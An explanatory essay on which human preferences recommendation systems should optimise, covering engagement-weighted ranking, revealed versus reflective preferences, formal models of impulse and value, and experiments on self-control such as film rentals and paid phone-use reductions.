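# Which human preferences recommendation systems should optimise, given evidence on human behaviour

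## How recommendation systems measure what people want

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, films or products, for a particular person. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted them later, and Twitter, now X, introduced a ranked feed only in 2016. Today these systems select much of what billions of people read and watch.

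Designers must give a recommendation system an objective, which is a quantity for it to maximise. On social media, the objective is mostly engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement-based ranking puts the content a user is most likely to click, reply to or watch at the top of the screen. Researchers often compare it with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

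Ranking by engagement makes sense as a service to users only if their behaviour is a fairly good sign of what they want. Researchers can study how good a sign it is, but when a person's wants conflict, which ones a system should serve is a moral question that evidence about behaviour cannot settle alone.

### From a post to a score

Large platforms build their feeds in much the same steps, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes. The software cannot examine billions of posts while the user waits, so it first uses a quick, rough filter to cut the pool to a few hundred candidates. X draws its candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a search through everyone else's posts.

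A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share, hide or otherwise act on each candidate post. It bases these estimates on how similar users have responded to similar posts. It measures similarity mostly by behaviour, so two users are similar if they have engaged with the same things, and two posts are similar if the same people have engaged with both.

The technique that made this work well came out of a contest that Netflix launched in 2006, when it published 100 million film ratings by half a million customers and offered a million dollars for the best predictions. The leading teams gave each film scores on a set of hidden qualities and each viewer scores for how much they liked those qualities, choosing the scores that best reproduced the known ratings. One quality might match "comedy", but the method works without such labels. Many newer systems represent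 users and posts as points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a short distance means a likely match.

Recommendation systems have plenty of behavioural data to learn from. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped. The systems' predictions are useful in aggregate but still poor for any one person and post. Users engage with less than 1% of recommendations on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

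The next step turns the separate predictions into one number:

score(user, post) = Σₐ w(a) × P(a | user, post)

Here *a* runs over the possible actions, P(a | user, post) is the predicted probability that this user takes action *a* on seeing this post, and w(a) is the weight the company gives that action. Weights for hiding a post or complaining about it are negative. The software sorts the candidates from highest to lowest score and then makes adjustments, for instance so that one prolific author does not fill the screen. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the...* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence as retrieve, rank and re-rank. It adds that the sum often includes predicted survey answers and scores from classifiers that look for breaches of the platform's rules.

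Suppose people tend to argue with post A, and tend to approve of post B but scroll past it. How a recommendation system ranks the two posts depends heavily on the weights it uses.

| | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score if a reply counts 10 and a like 1 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

A ranks first with the heavy weight on replies, and B ranks first with equal weights. The order flips when a reply counts for 1.875 times as much as a like. Both columns use the same predictions, and improving the model would not show which weights are right. Someone has to decide what a reply means, and a reply gets the same weight whether it comes from a friend offering sympathy or a stranger starting a fight.

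The 10-to-1 ratio is plausible, since Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X's published settings also have it. The weights in those settings multiply the probability that a particular viewer will complain, not the number of complaints a post has collected. X's developers added this correction after readers of the settings concluded that one complaint cancels 468 likes. Complaints are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking at all.

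Designers must also choose which actions to count. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, said that the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether a user reads a post to the end, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) cautioned that the effect on feeds was uncertain. Viewing time covers the many posts that people look at without reacting, but it is easy to measure wrongly. According to Playtech.ro's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste*, Musk has apologised for a fault that counted video viewing on iPhones twice, so that a four-second pause, for example, was recorded as eight seconds. If that account is right, the fault made users seem more interested in video than they were.

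### Why behaviour stands in for preference

The assumption that choice shows preference came from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from what they buy, without making any claim about the feelings behind the purchase. If a shopper buys apples when pears cost no more, the economist infers that the shopper prefers apples. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites Samuelson for this idea of revealed preference and classes the data behind most recommendation systems as revealed preference data.

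Engagement suited recommendation systems because it can be measured for every post, almost at once. The model predicts whether a user will click, and engineers can use the error to improve the next prediction. There is no comparable feedback on whether a post was a good use of the user's time. A company may care about revenue, or about whether users are glad they came, but neither helps a program that must pick the next post for one person within a fraction of a second. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that there is no good way to connect so small a decision to its long-term results.

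Star ratings, which the Netflix contest used, were a partial alternative to behavioural data because viewers report them. Franklin and colleagues write that the industry has largely dropped systems based on these ratings because they predict behaviour less well. That is a reasonable test if behaviour is what matters, but using it to judge which signal better reflects what people want assumes that their behaviour shows what they want.

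### Four kinds of preference

A man might open an app at eleven at night to see a clip a friend sent him, and still be watching short videos at half past twelve when he has to be up at six.

His *revealed preference* is what an analyst would infer from what he did. He watched for ninety minutes when he could have gone to sleep, which suggests a strong liking for short videos around midnight. The system will use that inference to rank videos for him tomorrow night.

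His *stated preference* is what he reports when asked. At breakfast he may well say that he would rather have stopped after the first clip. Such answers can also be unreliable, because people are not always honest and the wording of a question can change the reply. He might also have given a different answer if asked at midnight.

His *reflective preference* is what he would want after informed and unhurried thought. It may differ from both his behaviour and his answer at breakfast. If he looked at a week of his sleep records and a list of what he had watched, he might conclude that twenty minutes of comedy is a fine way to end the day and that the rest was a waste. Lazar and colleagues call this a considered preference, and require that the person have good information, a wider set of options than he had, and enough self-control. Others call it an ideal or idealised preference. Logs don't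 record this preference, so researchers have to estimate it.

A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. The man may wish that he found the videos easier to put down, or that he enjoyed novels as much. These wishes are about the kind of person he is, and he could have them while still wanting to watch videos tonight. Franklin and colleagues give the more serious example of people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and want to be rid of them.

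The last two kinds are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. To say what the man would want "on reflection", someone has to decide which conditions are good for reflecting, and Franklin and colleagues argue that this decision already draws on meta-preferences. They also warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary desire. Some people feel most themselves when they are excited or moved, and for them a judgement made calmly at the desk, with plenty of time, might be less authentic. A designer who promises to serve users' "true" preferences also takes a side in a separate dispute over how much moral weight each kind deserves.

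Late-night viewing does not always conflict with what the viewer wants. A nurse coming off a late shift might watch the same videos for the same ninety minutes and be entirely content with her evening, yet her viewing record would look just like his.

### Limited attention and automatic choice

Samuelson's shopper compares the apples and pears and takes what she prefers. In 1955 the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued instead that people choose with limited attention, information and time to calculate, and often settle for the first option that is good enough. This idea is now known as bounded rationality.

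People can't easily choose well in a feed, because they can't compare the next video with the thousands they might have seen instead, and they can't tell whether it is any good until they have watched some of it. They mostly consider what is in front of them. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, and people generally pay more attention to items near the top. If someone engages with the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, it is unclear how much of that reflects taste and how much reflects position. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists this among the problems that engineers must correct for, which is awkward because their own ranking determined the positions.

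Lack of information is only part of the problem, because someone may keep watching clips even though he knows he will be tired tomorrow. A self-control problem means doing more of something now than one would have chosen in advance, and better information may not fix it. Psychologists often explain such cases by distinguishing fast, automatic choices ("System 1") from slow, deliberate ones ("System 2"). Swiping to the next clip is closer to the first, and setting a screen-time limit in the morning is closer to the second.

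Lazar and colleagues use this distinction to object to current feeds. They say the signals a feed collects, such as pauses, clicks and likes, come largely from quick reactions, and the feed then shows people content they can take in with little thought. If that is right, the data over-represent the automatic side of each user. The objection is plausible, but their paper argues for a different design and does not measure the size of the bias.

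The two systems are a modelling convenience, not two separate agents inside the head. In the scheme that Franklin and colleagues use, automatic motivation is explicitly an umbrella term for desires, emotional reactions and habits, which may have little in common. The deliberate system is not always the wiser one, because automatic behaviour also includes useful habits, such as putting the phone in another room at ten.

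### Objections from inside the field

Researchers who build recommendation systems raised these doubts themselves. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) observed that their field relied on user behaviour both to run the systems and to judge whether they worked. They called for listening more to what people say about the items they like, what control they want over the results, and how they perceive the system. They also hoped for recommendations that support people's "better selves".

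Those two aims can diverge. Listening to users means taking their word for what they want. Ekstrand and Willemsen give the example of a system for changing behaviour, which would have to predict what people *should* choose in order to become healthier, fitter, more sustainable or culturally aware. If the man with the videos has said that he wants to sleep more, such a system helps him do what he asked, but if he never said so, somebody else has chosen the goal.

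Computer scientists had faced the problem of working out what users want before. In the 1960s, Warren Teitelman worked on a philosophy he called "Do What I Mean", under which a computer would correct a user's faulty instructions to match what the user intended. Critics replied that the program did what Teitelman meant rather than what the user meant. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) retell this story in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* before turning to recommendation. They accept that engagement is a bad measure of what people want and ask what should replace it.

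Their answer is a comic dialogue in which executives at Gamaface, an invented company whose product guides three billion people through the day, have to agree on a metric. Randy, the libertarian, wants to keep engagement and occasionally ask users to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are now doing what they most want to do, given their options. He expects low answers to reveal who is addicted. But the man at half past twelve could sincerely answer 8 and regret it in the morning.

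Harald, who studies users, therefore proposes to minimise regret. People would look back over a timeline of what they did and rate how well each activity fits their ideal self. Randy finds it disrespectful to override what someone wants now for the sake of an inferred ideal. Nichola, the ethicist, worries that regret is a poor guide, because the man might have regretted the alternative evening just as much, and a person with no regrets may not know what he missed. She would rather have the system draw on the experience of similar but older users, or follow a philosophy or religion that people choose for themselves. This makes it harder to answer Randy's complaint about outsiders setting the goals.

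The dialogue ends without a winner. Lyngs and colleagues conclude that every metric contains assumptions about human nature and the good life, and that few arguments for any one metric are decisive. They still consider some metrics better than others, and they rank clicks and time spent among the clearly worse ones. They give reasons for this ranking but don't test it, and a dialogue cannot show how often, or how far, people's clicks depart from what they would endorse.

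They suggest letting users choose how a system infers their preferences, so that one person could have Randy's metric and another Harald's. This respects disagreement about the good life better than a single formula would, but it depends on people making the choice. Lazar and colleagues note that only a small minority of users typically use the feed controls that platforms already offer.

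## Formal models of what behaviour can and cannot reveal

Economists and computer scientists have tried to work out exactly what an analyst can learn about people's preferences from their choices. Their models simplify people drastically, but they show which conclusions follow from behaviour alone and which also depend on an assumption about how people choose.

### The logit choice rule

People facing the same options do not always choose the same one, so an analyst needs a rule that leaves room for inconsistency. The usual one is the logit rule, which gives the probability that a person picks option *i*:

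P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the utility of option *i*, or how much the person wants it, and the sum runs over all the options. β measures how consistent the person's choices are. When β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. The economist Daniel McFadden, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on models of this kind, pioneered their use in marketing. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (Heymann, Vasile and Rohde, 2022) builds the same rule into a recommendation system for online shops.

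With only two options, A and B, the rule implies that the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals β times the utility gap between A and B. Suppose a user picks A 73% of the time. The odds are then about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. At least three accounts of this user fit that number equally well.

| Account of the user | Utility of A minus utility of B | β | Bias towards A | Predicted share for A |
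|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes A somewhat more, fairly consistent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Likes A a lot more, less consistent | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 73% |
| Likes B more, but something pulls towards A | −1 | 1 | 2 | 73% |

A million more choices of the same kind would make the 73% estimate more precise, but they would not help distinguish the three accounts, because all three predict 73%.

The difference between the first two rows is fairly harmless if the system only has to decide which item to put on top, since A should come first in both. It matters when a designer wants to know how much the user would lose by getting B, for instance to weigh that loss against someone else's gain. The bottom row is worse, because there the system should show B.

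Engineers can detect a bias caused by an item's position by shuffling the order. This method doesn't work when the bias comes from the item itself, as with a headline that people cannot resist but do not value, because the bias moves with the item.

Prices can help separate how strongly a shopper prefers an item from how consistently they choose it. In the shopping model of Heymann and colleagues, an item's utility is its monetary value to the shopper minus its price. If raising A's price by one euro cuts its share from 73% to 50%, the shopper seems to value A at one euro more than B. If the share falls only to 62%, the gap is two euros and the shopper is less consistent. This method doesn't carry over to posts in a feed, which have no price. Even in a shop it would miss the bias, because a shopper with a bias of 2 towards A would react to the price rise in exactly the same way. Heymann and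 colleagues tested their system only on simulated shoppers, since real sales records do not show what an item was truly worth to the buyer.

### Why behaviour does not separate wants from mistakes

The three accounts illustrate a result that holds for any behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, neither of which anyone can observe. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants to take it. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An analyst who sees only the behaviour has to infer both.

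Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for inferring preferences from behaviour, in which the analyst can already predict everything the person will do. Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

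The man who was still watching short videos at half past twelve may love them and be acting sensibly. He may want to sleep but be bad at stopping. He may even detest the videos and have a decision process that reliably picks what he likes least. The last account is absurd, but his viewing record doesn't rule it out. People reject it because of what they already believe about other people.

The natural reply is that an analyst should prefer the simplest account that fits. Scientists often escape this sort of ambiguity in that way, and Armstrong and Mindermann expected readers to suggest it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function together. Three very short accounts then come out near the top:

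- The man wants nothing in particular, and simply behaves as he does.
- At every moment he wants exactly what he then does, and he always gets it.
- At every moment he wants the opposite of what he does, and he always fails.

Each account is little longer than a list of the man's behaviour. No rival can be much shorter, because it must contain enough information to compute the same behaviour. The second account is revealed preference taken literally, and its appeal may be partly that it is short and can never be wrong about what he will do next.

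A sensible account of the man, with real tastes and recognisable weaknesses, is probably much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. Their example is anchoring, where irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed their offers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about across and within cultures, and sometimes change their own minds about.

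Favouring simple explanations also fails for a reason independent of that argument. If we reverse both parts of the sensible account, so that the man wants the opposite of everything and his planner picks the worst actions by that standard, the behaviour is unchanged and the description is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore gives us no way to distinguish even what a person wants from what the person wants to avoid. A technical way around this is to measure length in a programming language designed to make the right answer short, but the designer would need to know the right answer already.

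An assumption about how people go wrong does help. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they define what counts as a reasonable choice. One example is the logit rule without a bias term, which treats mistakes as random, so whatever a person picks most often is taken to be what they like best. This works tolerably when mistakes are random but fails when people keep making the same mistake. Other researchers build a particular weakness into the model, such as overvaluing the present, and estimate its strength along with the person's tastes. This works if they choose the right weakness, but choosing a wrong one can be worse than admitting ignorance, because the model will then assign high confidence to false conclusions.

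Asking people what they want also requires such an assumption, because answering a question is behaviour too. An analyst who trusts a survey assumes that people report their wants more faithfully than they act on them. That may well be true. People make judgements of this kind about one another every day, and they often agree on who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann take that agreement as a sign that humans share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

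The theorem shows that better prediction will not by itself correct a false assumption about how people choose. An engineer who treats viewing as a noisy sign of wanting has made such an assumption, and it looks weakest for the man at half past twelve. The theorem does not show that recommendation systems learn nothing about taste, because it allows for planners that no human being has.

### A session in which impulse takes over

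*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a more specific model of what can go wrong when a platform makes that assumption. The platform in the model aims to make its users as well off as possible, but it can see only how long they stay. The model leaves out advertising and profit so that any harm comes from misreading the user.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. They model the user as having a deliberate side and an impulsive side, borrowing the names System 2 and System 1. They use four quantities to describe what happens as the user moves from one item to the next.

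- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate side.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead, counted per item.
- *q*, which they call span, is the chance after each item that the deliberate side still wants more.
- *p*, which they call moreishness, is the chance that an item appeals to impulse strongly enough to carry the user straight on to the next one.

A session has two phases. The first lasts as long as the user's deliberate side is still interested, which is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q) items on average. Each item in this phase brings a net gain of v − W. Impulse makes no difference here, since the user wants to stay anyway.

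Then the deliberate side has had enough. If the item on the screen does not appeal to impulse, the user leaves at once. If it does, the user sees another item, and faces the same chance again. This second phase lasts p + p² + … items on average, or p/(1−p), and each of them costs the user W, because the items no longer bring any value and the time could have gone elsewhere. Adding the phases together gives, for a user who visits at all:

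utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

As *p* increases, sessions get longer and utility falls. The table shows this for W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| Content | p | q | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Holds real interest longer | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 3 |
| As moreish as the user will put up with | 0.714 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |
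| Slightly more moreish than that | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the platform tests a change that lengthens sessions from five items to six. The user is better off by 0.5 in one case and worse off by 1 in the other. Because session length is the same in both, the platform could not distinguish the two changes by measuring only length, even in a large and careful experiment.

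If a platform keeps moving in the wrong direction, session length rises until it peaks at 7.5 items, when *p* is about 0.714. At that point, the second phase has cancelled out everything the user gained in the first. Beyond it, the user's deliberate side decides that the visit is not worth making, and the user stays away. The company would see its most engaged user suddenly delete the app, with no warning from session length. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and prove that it happens whatever the starting values, provided that only moreishness changes and the user was gaining something to begin with.

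### The assumptions behind the result

The sudden exit depends on the user's deliberate side correctly predicting how much time impulse will waste. It cannot stop an impulse once it starts, but it uses this prediction to decide whether to open the app. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.8 and the user underestimates it. By the same formulas, each session would last nine items and leave the user worse off by 1.5, and the user would keep coming back. The model therefore probably understates the harm to people who underestimate *p*, and these people never make the exit that might alert the platform.

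The model also assumes that items seen after the user has had enough are worth nothing. That would be wrong for the nurse who is content with her ninety minutes, and the harm from impulse would be smaller or absent. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the deliberate side's preferences as the person's own, a choice that needs a moral justification. They treat items as statistically alike throughout a session and users as unchanging, so the model leaves out habits that build up over months and tastes that a feed might alter.

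Exactly how interest runs out matters less. Kleinberg and colleagues worked out a second version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, rather than interest ending at a random moment, and the user behaves similarly.

### When engagement is a good guide

In the model, engagement can still track user happiness. If *p* is zero and the platform improves its content by raising both *v* and *q*, longer sessions mean happier users, as revealed preference implies.

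Moreishness is not always bad either, because people often value the things that grab them. Suppose, with the same starting numbers, that each increase in *p* comes with an equal increase in *v*. Utility then rises from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0, when *p* is 0.55 and a session lasts 6.2 items. Up to that point, a platform that maximised session length would also benefit its users. If it continued, sessions would reach their maximum length of 11.9 items, where the user gains nothing. A platform could therefore have good evidence from its early years that engagement and satisfaction rise together and still be wrong to rely on it later.

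Session length and utility can also diverge without impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the longest sessions is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest longer while being worth less per item. They give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Content with q = 0.9 and v = 1.2 doubles session length from the starting point but lowers utility from 2.5 to 2, without any loss of self-control.

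Those two possibilities also imply that a platform can safely rely on engagement if none of its content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same per item. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate a limit on how much utility users can lose under these conditions. If *p* never exceeds 0.02, and every item type has an average value within 0.02 of 1.5, a user whose ideal session is five items loses at most about 0.23. If *p* can be as high as 0.5, the limit rises to about 1.7. The platform would still need to know that its content meets the conditions, which it cannot learn from session lengths.

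### What else a platform could measure

Kleinberg and colleagues show how platforms can use other evidence within their model. The most direct evidence is a survey after the session. Although a company cannot ask everyone about everything, it can survey enough people to learn whether changes that lengthen sessions also make users more satisfied.

A test of whether moreish content hurts people should compare versions of the feed, because comparing long sessions with short ones can hide the harm. In the model with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8, a session of ten items leaves the user about 2.6 better off on average, and a session of two items only about 0.4, because long sessions mostly happen when the user is really interested. Yet moreishness reduces this user's benefit from an average visit by 40%. Long sessions are reliably worse than short ones only when impulse outlasts interest, that is, when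 *p* is greater than *q*.

Counting users also helps. As content becomes more moreish, people with better alternatives leave first, while the rest stay longer. A company that tracks only time spent per active user will see an improvement. If it also tracks the number of active users, it may notice that something is wrong.

Platforms can test whether content is moreish by changing their design. A prompt to take a break should make little difference to someone who is still interested, but it gives someone continuing on impulse a chance to stop. If many users leave straight after the prompt, the content is probably moreish. Similarly, if switching on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, a platform might conclude that the gossip is more moreish. This conclusion depends on a prior belief that autoplay works on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues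 say that such beliefs cannot come from the data alone, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's point in a practical setting.

The number of suggestions on the screen also matters. A longer list helps someone who chooses deliberately, but each extra thumbnail is another chance to trigger an impulse. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two thumbnails and 65% with ten. The list that keeps people on the platform longest is usually longer than the list that serves them best, although Kleinberg and colleagues also found a counterexample.

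### Inferring value from return visits

A person halfway through a feed may be acting on impulse, but the decision to come back next week is more likely to be considered. *System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, proposes a recommendation method based on this idea. The method ignores how long people stay and estimates what they value from when they return.

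They model visits in the way that seismologists model earthquakes and aftershocks, with each event making further events more likely for a while. The expected rate of visits at any moment is

μ + Σ [a₁d₁ exp(−d₁s) + a₂d₂ exp(−d₂s)]

where μ is a background rate, the sum runs over past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. The quantity a₁ is the number of further visits that a session triggers through its impulsive appeal, and a₂ is the number it triggers through its value to the user. Both depend on what the user saw. The effects fade at the rates d₁ and d₂, and the crucial assumption is that impulse fades faster. With the rates in their main test, 4 and 1, only 2% of the impulsive effect remains after one unit of time, compared with 37% of the effect of value.

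If the two rates differ, each leaves its own pattern in the timing of visits. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a system with enough data can then recover both sets of tastes, so it can rank items by value alone. The proof assumes that the user has seen a wide enough variety of items and that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. The second assumption is hard to meet for a feed that updates after every visit.

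This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the mathematics separates a fast-fading influence from a slow-fading one, and the researchers supply the labels "impulse" and "value". If the man with the videos opens the app every night at eleven out of habit, the influence on him fades slowly, so the method would count the videos as having lasting value and show him more of them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive use. They point to studies in which satisfaction and long-term retention go together, and expect their method to be roughly right for users on average.

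They tested the method only on artificial data generated from their own model. One simulated user chose among 1,000 items, and the estimates of that user's tastes improved with more visits. Ranking by estimated value achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by engagement, which they represented as an equal mix of impulse and value, achieved only about half as much, even when impulse and value conflicted slightly. The choice of ranking mattered much less when most available items were valuable.

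In the same tests, the method estimated the user's tastes very poorly when both influences faded at the same rate. The amount of data is also a concern, because that test used 1,024 runs of 1,000 visits each for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce as many visits. A platform could pool the records of people who behave alike, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but it would then have to assume that those people also value the same things.

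Return visits are also a poor target to maximise directly. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could gain daily users by designing every session to leave them wanting as much more as possible, so that they return on a new impulse before the last one has faded. They propose using visits as evidence of value and ranking content to maximise that value.

### Separating temptation from enrichment

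A further difficulty with ranking by value is that people may not choose what the system recommends. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) give an example in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

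In the model, every item has two scores for each user: enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two scores. One option is always outside the platform, and it may be better or worse than anything the platform offers.

Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of one quarter and temptation a weight of three quarters. The scores below are invented, but the kinds of activity come from Anwar and colleagues' examples.

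| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Revising for an exam (off the platform) | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If the alternative is gambling, recommending the lecture achieves nothing, because the user will gamble anyway. The popular science show is the best choice because it is just tempting enough to keep the user from gambling. Even the cat video does more good than the lecture. If the alternative is revising for an exam, the show would draw the user away from something better, so the system does best by offering only the lecture, which the user will ignore in order to revise.

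Adding a suggestion can also harm the user. In ordinary models of choice, an extra option does no harm because the user can ignore it. Here, when a cat video is placed beside the popular science show, the user chooses the cat video, and their enrichment drops from 5 to 1.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a simple rule gives the best result over any number of rounds. The platform scores each item by multiplying its enrichment by the chance that the user will choose it, then adding the average enrichment of the outside option multiplied by the chance that the user will choose that instead. It recommends the item with the highest score. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment.

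In practice the platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation from what people choose and how they rate it afterwards. The method assumes that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, because people usually stop and think before they rate something. This assumption is plausible, and it is a reason to return to the star ratings that the industry has largely dropped. It is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If people give high ratings to films they feel they ought to admire, the system will wrongly count those ratings as evidence of enrichment. The platform must also find out, perhaps through short surveys, how enriching its users' other activities are on average.

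Anwar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated users and 250 items to compare their method with systems that ranked by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks. Their method gave users the most enrichment in every setting they report, including those where it had to estimate the scores. When the alternatives off the platform were worse than the content on it, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment because it kept users away from those alternatives. This result is awkward for critics of engagement, though it depends on how the researchers set up the alternatives.

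A further test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It contains no record of which films people saw recommended and passed over, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices. They assumed that the ratings measured only enrichment, estimated how tempting each film was, treated those estimates as the truth, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their method again performed best. The ratings came from real people, but nobody in the test chose a film because of the new method. The test therefore shows that the method can be run on realistic data, but not whether it would benefit viewers.

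They expect the model to fit YouTube or Netflix better than a social feed. A viewer chooses a film and may turn down a recommendation, but someone scrolling through short posts takes in most of them as soon as they appear.

### How large the problem might be

These models prove that a well-meaning platform can make its users worse off while its metrics improve, and that a sincere effort to recommend worthy films can lead people to do something worse. Both can happen even when the company isn't greedy and the users aren't foolish.

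How often it happens depends on quantities that none of the papers measures on a real platform. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, with the starting numbers used above, a user loses about 4% of the benefit of a visit when moreishness is 0.1, which hardly anyone would notice, and 93% when it is 0.7. The algebra is valid for both values, so researchers have to observe people who are trying to stop to find out which is closer to the truth.

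## Experiments on self-control, habit and regret

A viewing record shows what someone watched, but not what they had planned to watch. Economists who study self-control therefore compare what people choose in advance with what they do when the time comes. If the two regularly differ, at least one is a poor guide to what people want.

### Rented films that stay unwatched

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, made this comparison with records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee to keep three films at home for as long as they liked. They chose films in advance by adding them to an online queue, then chose again on the evening they picked one to watch. Quickflix sent the next film only after a customer returned one, so an unwatched disc took up one of the three rentals.

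The records cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006. The researchers had 145 American volunteers rate films on how much they felt they *should* watch them, for some lasting benefit, and how much they *wanted* to watch them. They then subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score. Quickflix stocked 500 of the rated films, and the researchers used the features of those films, such as genre and age, to estimate scores for the rest of its catalogue. Documentaries scored highest, and anime and horror films scored low.

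The same customer kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) by which it leaned towards "should", or about six hours on the average rental of 12 days. The predicted gap between two extreme films, the 1942 war documentary *Kokoda Frontline* and the action film *Alien vs. Predator*, is a day and a half.

Customers also returned films out of the order in which they had rented them, and did so more often when the earlier film was the more worthy one. In 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other, customers returned the later film before the earlier one 13.3% of the time when the earlier film was more worthy, compared with 11.3% when it was more tempting. The true difference may be larger, because in some pairs the customer had probably watched the earlier film before the later one arrived.

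This effect is small, and Milkman and colleagues did not run an experiment. They knew when customers returned each disc but not when they watched it, and someone may sensibly save a demanding documentary for a free evening. But they point out that the gap in holding times shrank as customers gained experience with the service, which suggests that people were learning to correct a mistake. When the researchers analysed customers individually, only 55% kept worthier films longer.

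### Paying people to use their phones less

A randomised experiment can separate such explanations better, because the researchers decide who gets help with self-control. In *Digital Addiction* (2021; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song analysed one that ran from March to July 2020 with 1,933 American adults. They define addiction as habit formation, where using something today makes a person want it more later, combined with a self-control problem.

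Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day. The paper's figures for "social media" cover all six, so they include ordinary web browsing.

At the start, 42% of participants said they had used their phones the right amount over the past three weeks, and only 0.5% said they had used them too little. Those who said they had used them too much would ideally have used them 34% less. This is close to the regret measure that Harald proposes in the Gamaface dialogue. The average participant wanted 22% less Facebook, no change in email, news or maps, and slightly more music and podcasts.

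The researchers then offered a random quarter of participants money to cut down over a three-week period starting three weeks later. The offer paid $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, which is $2.50 for each hour avoided. During those three weeks, the group used the six apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 39%. After the payment ended, they still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

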